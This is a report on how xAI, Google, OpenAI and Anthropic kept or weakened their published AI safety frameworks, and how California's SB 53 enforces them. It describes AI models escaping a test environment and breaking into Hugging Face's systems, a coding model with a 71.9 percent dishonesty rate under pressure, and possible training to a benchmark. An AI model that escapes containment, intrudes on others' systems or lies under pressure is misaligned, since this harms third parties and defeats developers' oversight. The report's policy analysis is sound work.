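xAI had not joined the White House commitments, but it had signed in Seoul, as Fortune (2025) pointed out when the company released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. Its safety framework was late as well. The draft it published in February 2025 applied only to future models "not currently in development", and xAI promised a full version within three months. The Midas Project noticed when that deadline, May 10, passed without one, according to Dataconomy.

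xAI published the full version of its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) on August 20, six months after the date it had accepted in Seoul. Under the framework, the company would deploy a system only on condition of "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a threshold that anyone could check. MASK is a benchmark that asks a model the same thing twice, once neutrally and once under pressure to give a false answer. In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model's answer under pressure contradicts its neutral answer, the test counts it as a lie.

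About a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software. xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent in the model card.

Stein-Perlman was the first to point out the number, on his site AI Lab Watch. The Midas Project later recorded it on Watchtower, its dashboard of changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* brought the accusation to a business audience around the end of September. Stein-Perlman told the publication that xAI was breaking its policy and "trying to do so quietly".

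xAI's defense is in the model card. It argued that the model was weaker than Grok 4 in abilities that could be misused, and that since it was meant for coding and few people would use it as a general assistant, the MASK result did not "currently pose serious concerns". But the framework's limit applied to "system deployment" without any exception for coding models or weaker ones. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026), writing for The Midas Project, also argued that loss of human control is if anything a greater risk with models that carry out tasks on their own, as coding models do. xAI could have announced an exception with its reasons before the release, which the Seoul text permits. It gave the reasons and left the rule as it was.

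This was a much clearer breach than Google's, because the promise contained a number and the company published the result. But the number was close to worthless as a safety measure. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), Stein-Perlman objects that MASK measures whether a model will lie when someone pushes it to, which has little to do with whether it might pursue goals of its own. He also considers a limit of 50 percent far too lenient. The cases in which a model doesn't lie include evasive answers and refusals as well as honest answers. Grok 2, an older model, lied in 63 percent of cases and was honest in only 14 percent.

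xAI's next model to attract attention on this point, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent by Gallagher's account, which put it just inside the limit. xAI may have improved the model's honesty or merely trained it toward the test, and a score one point under the line is what either would produce. Holding a company to a badly chosen number can push it to meet the number without making its models any safer.

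Stein-Perlman also found a change to Grok 4's model card that bears on the promise to explain the role of outsiders. The first version, which xAI published along with the framework, credited the UK's AI Security Institute with testing the model's hacking abilities. A day or two later, xAI had removed the reference to the institute without announcing the change. The card still cited third-party testing as evidence that Grok 4 was less capable than a human professional. No one outside the two organizations seems to know why xAI removed the name.

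### The Deep Think update

The Midas Project's other charge also concerns Google. On February 12, 2026, the company released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer reasoning before it answers. The update scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) gives this result along with others on academic knowledge and science olympiads.

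Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company assesses the risks of a new frontier model when it first releases it to the public, and of later versions if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations for the update. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had also run "additional safety evaluations", and that these had confirmed the model was safe to release.

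A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher concludes that the new Deep Think had probably been running on this model before its release, and that users had access to it for seven days while Google pointed to tests of the previous model.

The first half of that conclusion is an inference from the timing and the jump in scores. The jump may be smaller than it looks, because an earlier version of Deep Think might already have scored well above the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Still, it is hard to call a rise of that size immaterial. The clause refers to "performance" in general, so Google cannot easily argue that only a rise in dangerous abilities would count.

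Whether Google broke the clause depends on how thorough its additional, unpublished evaluations were, because the clause required it to conduct a further assessment but not to publish one. Google's two answers are hard to reconcile, though. If it believed the old evaluations covered the update, it had less reason to run new ones, and it could have mentioned any new ones in its first answer. The Seoul promise of public transparency would have called for some account of the new tests, subject to its exceptions, but The Midas Project based its charge on Google's framework.

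Two months later, on April 17, 2026, Google revised the framework. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, highlights "material capability change assessments", which help the company decide whether an updated model's capabilities have increased enough to need a new risk assessment. The Midas Project had questioned that same judgment. The revision also reorganized the risk process into five steps and added a glossary and a section on governance. Google may have planned these changes before February.

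### What the companies did afterwards

Google's later releases came with more documentation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated August 1, 2025, four weeks before the open letter, so the letter cannot have prompted it, though the press criticism in April might have. In November 2025, Google published a separate report assessing Gemini 3 Pro against the company's safety framework, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Gemini 3.1 Pro had its model card at release.

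xAI changed more, though it started from much further back. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April 2026, describes giving outside evaluators an early version of the model to test, with a focus on catastrophic risks. In July 2025 the company had released Grok 4 with no report at all.

The letter's clearest effect was that Google disclosed more about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had not answered questions about government testing for five months, but when TIME asked about the letter, the company named three testers and admitted that the British institute had received the model late. Google had ignored Fortune's questions in April, and the main change since then was that 60 parliamentarians had signed the letter.

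The pressure gets less credit for the later reports, because by then Google had other reasons to publish them. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google told Fortune in May 2025, three months before the letter, that a longer technical report was coming. That August, OpenAI published a safety report on the same day as its GPT-5 model, so a late report from Google would have compared badly with its main rival's. In late September, between the letter and the release of Gemini 3 Pro, California passed a law requiring the largest AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The European Union's code of practice imposed similar duties on the companies that signed it.

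xAI's documents point to the law most directly. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it published on the last day of December, states near the beginning that it complies with the California act, and the June 2026 version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), borrows terms from the European code.

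## California's law and the disputes over OpenAI's own framework

The California act that xAI cites is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and most of its requirements took effect on January 1, 2026. It made safety frameworks, which AI companies had been publishing by choice, a legal requirement. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) justifies this in its opening findings on the grounds that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as good practice, but not all of them reported enough to protect the public.

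Lawmakers had first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have imposed safety and testing obligations on developers of large models. Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and asked a working group to study the question instead. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the group's report as the basis of SB 53. It also notes that the legislature removed independent safety audits from the new bill. The core of the remaining bill was a practice that the companies had already adopted.

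### What a large developer must do

The act covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train and puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each of these companies must publish a safety framework on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, and the risks from models it uses internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

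Other duties in the act would have settled much of the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro. A large developer must now publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results on or before the day it releases a new frontier model. Google published its model card 22 days after the release. Under the act, a model is deployed once the company makes it available to third parties, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. An "experimental" label would therefore be a weak excuse for delay when a model is open to hundreds of millions of people. The company must also report "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". It does not have to name the evaluators, which PauseAI UK had wanted Google to do.

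These duties concern "catastrophic risk", which has a narrow definition. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
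- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition does not cover bias, loss of privacy or the everyday errors that EPIC complained about, so the act does not enforce companies' promises on those subjects.

SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and bars large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their frameworks. A company has a defense if its statement was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith.

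SB 53's final sections set penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. Unions could bring cases themselves under the Bangladesh Accord, but a watchdog group that finds a breach of SB 53 can only publish its evidence and hope that the attorney general acts. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that enforcement would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The act does forbid companies to retaliate against safety staff who report violations to the attorney general. Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block.

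### The company still chooses the promise

SB 53 lists the subjects that a framework must cover but lets the company decide what to promise on each. A company must define its thresholds but may set them as high as it likes. For example, if the act had been in force in August 2025 and had covered Grok Code Fast 1, xAI could have faced a penalty for releasing the model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent, because its own limit was 50 percent. The same release would have complied if xAI had set its limit at 75 percent.

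The company may also weaken the framework. It must publicly justify a material change within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change. On the act's wording, a company could drop a safeguard, release a model the same week and publish its explanation three weeks later.

Making a promise enforceable also gives the company a reason to promise less, much as Tørstad and Wiborg argue about governments' climate pledges.

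### New York and Europe

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states. Gallagher describes both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as requiring frontier companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, while leaving the substance and the checking to the companies. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* says the New York measure, like SB 53, was aimed only at large frontier developers.

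In the European Union, the binding law came first. The AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and the voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. OpenAI signed the code in the summer of 2025, CIO Dive reports. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the AI Act to sell in Europe, so signing mainly affects how it complies.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 as its compliance document for both California and Europe, shows the Code's effect on a signatory. OpenAI commits to deciding every six months whether the risk reports for its most capable models need updating. If it finds that it is not adhering to the Code, it will draw up and carry out a plan to correct this. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for European purposes.

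Signing the Code also seems to have led OpenAI to restore a risk it had dropped. In April 2025 the company stopped tracking persuasion in its safety framework, saying it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. The 2026 document lists "harmful manipulation", including election interference, as one of four risk categories. SB 53's definition does not cover manipulation, so the category probably comes from the European Code. But OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and sets no capability levels for it, although it does for the other three.

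### OpenAI's first "High" rating for hacking

The first public accusation of a breach of SB 53 came about five weeks after the act took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

The framework tracks dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model is High if it could significantly increase existing dangers, and Critical if it could create an unprecedented kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a High model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

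The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model was the first to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. In one of these, a set of simulated network attacks, it completed 80 percent of the scenarios, compared with 53 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the High level, so it applied the rating as a precaution.

A High rating in cybersecurity calls for four measures:

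- strong security controls, for example against theft of the model;
- safeguards against misuse by outside customers;
- safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developers' intentions, when the company uses the model internally on a large scale;
- work on better policies and tools for cyberdefense.

The system card describes the protections against misuse at length. To guard against misalignment, OpenAI had a system that reviewed its staff's use of its coding models after the fact. The company acknowledged that this system could not prevent harm well enough to support a formal safeguards report on internal use.

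The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore California law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the company said it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. OpenAI had set out its defense in the system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every model rated High in cybersecurity needed the misalignment safeguards for internal use. It said it had meant to require them only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

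### The framework's words and the two readings

Four passages in the Preparedness Framework bear on the dispute.

| Passage | Content | Reading it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cybersecurity | Requires misalignment safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy | The Midas Project's |
| Risks of High cybersecurity | Warns that models able to bypass OpenAI's controls could be dangerous "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI's |
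| Response to long-range autonomy | Requires a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category | Either |
| Appendix on misaligned models | Lists a lack of autonomy, shown by tests, as one way to demonstrate that the risk is low enough | The Midas Project's |

The framework's requirement has one condition, large-scale internal use, and OpenAI did not deny that this applied. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears only in the description of the risk. OpenAI's reading still has some logic, because the framework gives one reason for worrying about a misaligned model with hacking skills, and that reason involves autonomy. If the model can't act alone for long, the safeguards have little to guard against.

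The appendix is the biggest problem for OpenAI's reading. It lists lack of autonomy as one way to satisfy the safeguards requirement, which would be unnecessary if the requirement never applied to models without autonomy. This suggests that OpenAI should have produced evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could not act autonomously, and the appendix mentions long-range autonomy tests as evidence. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests of this kind and relied on substitutes. The appendix is only "illustrative", however, and OpenAI could have argued that its substitute tests met the requirement. It argued instead that the requirement did not apply.

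The evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy was mixed. OpenAI itself wrote that the model's hacking results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's AI testing center, which had early access, saw it make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. But the security firm Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in its test of planning and executing multi-stage operations. OpenAI told Nolan that its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the judgment.

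OpenAI was also more cautious about hacking than about long-range autonomy. It rated the model High in hacking because it could not rule the ability out, but treated long-range autonomy as absent because it had no evidence of it, even though it lacked a good test. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, the safeguards would have been required even under its own reading of the framework.

Other outsiders sided with the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher adds that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion.

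### Who decides what a framework means

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. Gallagher objects that no independent body can settle a dispute over safeguards before a model ships. Under SB 53 a judge could settle it afterwards, but only if the attorney general sues.

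Such a case might charge OpenAI with failing to comply with its framework. The act's good-faith defense covers statements and does not mention compliance, so an honest misreading might not excuse a breach, though it could reduce the penalty. The case might separately charge OpenAI with misleading the public by writing in the system card's introduction that the High rating was "activating the associated safeguards". The good-faith defense would apply to that charge, and OpenAI could point out that the same document disclosed its narrower reading.

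OpenAI could easily have avoided the dispute by adding the autonomy condition to the framework before the release and publishing a justification, which would have satisfied SB 53. The Midas Project similarly argued that a company with unclear rules should clarify them before it releases a model. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Nolan that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

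### A separate document for the law

In February, both the Midas Project and Nolan treated the Preparedness Framework as the document that SB 53 had made binding. On May 28, OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic had published a separate compliance document earlier, just before the law took effect.

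The *Frontier Governance Framework*, the legal document, has a stricter threshold for harm than the Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* uses figures close to California's, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

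The legal document is weaker than the Preparedness Framework on what happens when a model becomes extremely dangerous. If a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, the framework commits OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The legal document repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word, as the top tier of its cybersecurity risks, but leaves out the promise to halt. In it, OpenAI promises only not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and says it may approve continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable.

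SB 53 penalizes a company for failing to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has now told the public which document that is. If that designation holds, the promise to halt is voluntary again. The act might still cover it through the ban on misleading statements, which applies to anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. But proving that OpenAI never meant to keep the promise would be much harder than proving that it didn't halt.

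### The Hugging Face incident and the "Critical" threshold

Doubts soon arose about the promise to halt. In July 2026, according to OpenAI, two of its models escaped from a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a stronger, unreleased model.

*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several experts thought the models had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would put Critical-level safeguards in place before continuing. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

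A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies against well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

Johnston thought that a plain reading put the models over the threshold, but he conceded that the phrase "all severity levels" left room for doubt. It was unclear whether the flaws the models had used were serious enough, and the threshold might require a model to show it could take deep control of a computer's operating system. This part of the definition also requires finding flaws in "many" critical systems, which is not the same as breaking into one company.

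The other part of the definition doesn't mention severity levels, so the doubt Johnston raised would not help OpenAI there. By his account, the model worked on its own over a weekend and tried different approaches. The remaining questions are whether Hugging Face counts as a "hardened" target, whether the strategy was "novel", and how general a goal the models had. Outsiders would need OpenAI's records to answer the last one.

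When OpenAI published this version of the framework in April 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the High threshold for cybersecurity sounded vague and the Critical one "extremely high". A company that sets a very high threshold will rarely have to act on it, and can argue that even a serious incident fell short of it.

The incident also revived the February dispute. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High, and the models had reportedly operated independently for days, which looks like long-range autonomy. OpenAI's own interpretation of its framework would then have required the misalignment safeguards, and Johnston asked where they were. OpenAI could perhaps have replied that a test is not "large-scale internal deployment". It did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the Critical threshold. A spokesperson said the company was reviewing the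 incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

### A partial halt

OpenAI gave a partial answer on August 7 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company wrote that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, but could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the incident, had reached Critical. It did not name the other model in the incident or explain how the break-in had affected the ratings.

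OpenAI then paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet its new, stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for the latest models the company intended to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, while smaller-scale training and testing continued.

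Whether this kept the promise depends on two details of the wording. The framework requires a halt when a model reaches Critical, and OpenAI had concluded only that Astra might have reached it. But the company had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High when it had concluded only that the model might be, and by the same practice it should have treated Astra as Critical. The framework also requires OpenAI to halt until it has "specified" adequate safeguards, which could mean that the halt may end once the company has written the standards down. But elsewhere the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. OpenAI slowed Astra's development considerably but let some work continue under stricter controls.

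Still, the company gave up something of value, since the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. This is better evidence of a framework affecting conduct than a model card published late, although OpenAI had other reasons to act, since a company whose models have just broken into another business would want to secure its own systems whatever it had promised. In its August 18 post, OpenAI cited both the incident and the Astra results, so the framework's effect can't be separated from that of the embarrassment. The experts' public questions came two weeks before the Astra announcement, but OpenAI did not present its measures as a response to them.

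In April 2025 OpenAI wrote in its Preparedness Framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on August 18 the company was still rewriting the framework, most of which dated back to 2023.

### What the state can see

In response to the February accusation, the California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. A penalty under SB 53 requires a lawsuit, which would normally be public, but an investigation that ends without one may never become public.

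The act's reporting rules don't give the public much more information. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These reports and summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the office must publish an annual report with anonymized, combined information about incidents.

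It is unclear whether California's law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. Some kinds of critical safety incident require a death or bodily injury, and another requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The closest fit is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to bring out that behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that breaks out of a test environment without deceiving anyone might not qualify.

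### Should companies write their own standards?

Dean Ball, a policy writer who has advised the White House on AI, has defended the approach behind SB 53. According to Gallagher's summary, Ball argues that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so the freedom the act leaves to companies is arguably a strength, and that people who understand the technology should lead.

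OpenAI's experience with its hacking tests supports him. In the ten months before GPT-5.3-Codex, the company introduced a simulated network exercise, replaced many older challenges that had become trivial, and repeatedly added harder scenarios. If a legislature had written the 2025 versions into law, companies might have had to keep running tests that were no longer very informative. California's legislators saw the problem too. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year from 2027, even to basic definitions such as what counts as a frontier model.

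Writing for The Midas Project, Gallagher argues that companies writing their own rules will settle on weak ones. She says current laws set few minimum standards for a framework's content, provide no independent check that a company followed it, and don't stop a company from weakening it when it becomes inconvenient. She adds that a fine of $1 million will not deter a company valued at $730 billion.

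Outside audits would fill only one of these gaps. A company that wrote its document to be easy to satisfy would pass an audit against it. Audits would have helped in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, where the framework contained a real requirement and the argument was over whether it applied. They would help less with the promise to halt, which OpenAI left out of its legal document.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Gallagher concedes that Ball is probably right that policymakers shouldn't write the technical standards. Her alternative is modeled on accounting. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private nonprofit, writes the rules for public companies under the supervision of a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder, have proposed something similar for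 AI. Governments would set the outcomes, then license and oversee competing private bodies that develop the methods for achieving them.

This would answer Ball's worry about slow legislators, but the private bodies would need expertise now concentrated in the companies they would supervise. They would also compete for those companies' business, which could tempt them to be lenient. Nobody had set up such a system when Gallagher wrote. In March 2026 the White House instead recommended that Congress override state AI laws without creating any federal requirement for safety frameworks. SB 53 yields to federal law wherever the two conflict, so if Congress took that advice, companies' frameworks could become voluntary again.

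## Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

OpenAI kept its promise to halt dangerous development but disputed what its framework required. Anthropic, which had made a similar promise in 2023, publicly withdrew it in February 2026 and explained why.

### The policy of 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. "Scaling" means building larger and more capable models. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a stated level of ability, such as knowing enough biology to help someone make a weapon, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL, and reserved ASL-3 for models more dangerous than those of the time. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company committed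 to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", according to the 2023 text reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

METR, which evaluates AI models, had developed the idea that year with Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the later rewrite. His account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), lists three aims: to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that laws could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal.

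The promise had gaps from the start. Anthropic deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, so nobody could say exactly which safeguards it would need before ending a pause. The policy also had an escape clause, which Anthropic later broadened, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Williams and Freund's comparison of the old and new policies for the research organization GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do so if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the danger from AI, including its own, and press the US government to act.

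### What others copied

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have followed Anthropic. Supporters had hoped laws would come next. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, a 2023 essay, argued that voluntary action would not be enough, but that companies' policies would make regulation easier by showing what was already common practice.

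That is roughly what happened in California, New York and Europe. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. But lawmakers copied the published framework and left out the pause, which therefore still depended on Anthropic's word. Karnofsky writes that no law has come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards, or a halt when they are missing.

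For a while the policy affected what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company could no longer make a good case that its newest model posed little risk of helping novices produce chemical or biological weapons, so it activated ASL-3. Much of the work went into classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. According to Karnofsky, engineers had to build them into the products and keep their running costs low, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and partners that sold access to the models had to run the same checks. He believes Anthropic would not have reached this level of protection without something like the RSP, though he is unsure whether it was worth the effort.

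The security side of ASL-3 was less successful. Staff disagreed about whether it required protecting model weights from skilled employees with authorized access. The version Anthropic issued that same month excluded such insiders from the standard. Two months earlier, the company had dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time its models reached the current one. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had cited a commitment of this kind when he defended the policy against a skeptic. Anthropic listed both changes in its changelog, but critics were already accusing it of retreating, as in the May 2025 post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

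### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before 3.0, described itself in its opening lines as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, and no longer contains that commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

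| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause, unless competitors were going ahead without equivalent safeguards | No general promise to pause |
| ASL-3 protections | In force since May 2025 | Anthropic will maintain or improve them |
| Security against state-backed hackers | Expected at higher levels, but never clearly defined | A recommendation to the whole industry |
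| AI that automates AI research | Two thresholds; at the lower one, Anthropic owed a written case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels | One threshold, at the level of the old higher one |
| Public reporting | System cards and some reports on safeguards | System cards, a Risk Report every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals |

Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will add stronger ones if others do, or if it has a clear lead.

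An appendix contains what remains of the promise to delay. It covers "highly capable" models, meaning those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, but it has not yet done so itself. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless rival, or when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which Karnofsky thinks will often be the case. He rates both the benefits and the drawbacks of these promises as "pretty low".

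The most substantial addition is the Risk Reports, which cover every publicly released model and internal models that pose significant extra risk. In them, Anthropic must explain why it believes the benefits justify the dangers. If it goes ahead partly because competitors are just as dangerous, it must compare itself with them and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. When that argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

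Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. Anthropic's own officers and overseers decide whether a report meets those conditions. In April 2026 the company gave the trust the power to request a review and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026).

The safety goals in the roadmap are public but, in Anthropic's words, "not hard commitments". By April 2 the company had announced achieving two of them. One was to launch research projects on unconventional ways of securing its systems, though launching projects gives little indication of whether they will succeed. Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

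### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If it stopped while others continued, it says, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* (2026) quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

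Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. But the evidence was less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Karnofsky argues that a company that paused on such evidence would look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff.

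He also argues that the promise put pressure on Anthropic's own judgment. The higher levels seemed to require security that could stop state-backed hackers, and he saw no way to achieve it within about two years except by pausing, perhaps for years. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could therefore have badly damaged the company. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure and wanted to remove it.

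This admission deserves some weight because it doesn't flatter the company. It also supports a remedy other than the one Anthropic chose. The pressure arose because Anthropic itself decided whether its models had crossed the threshold that would require it to pause. An outside judge would have reduced that pressure while keeping the promise, although it would not have solved the problem of competitors. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also pointed out that Karnofsky has a financial interest in Anthropic through his wife.

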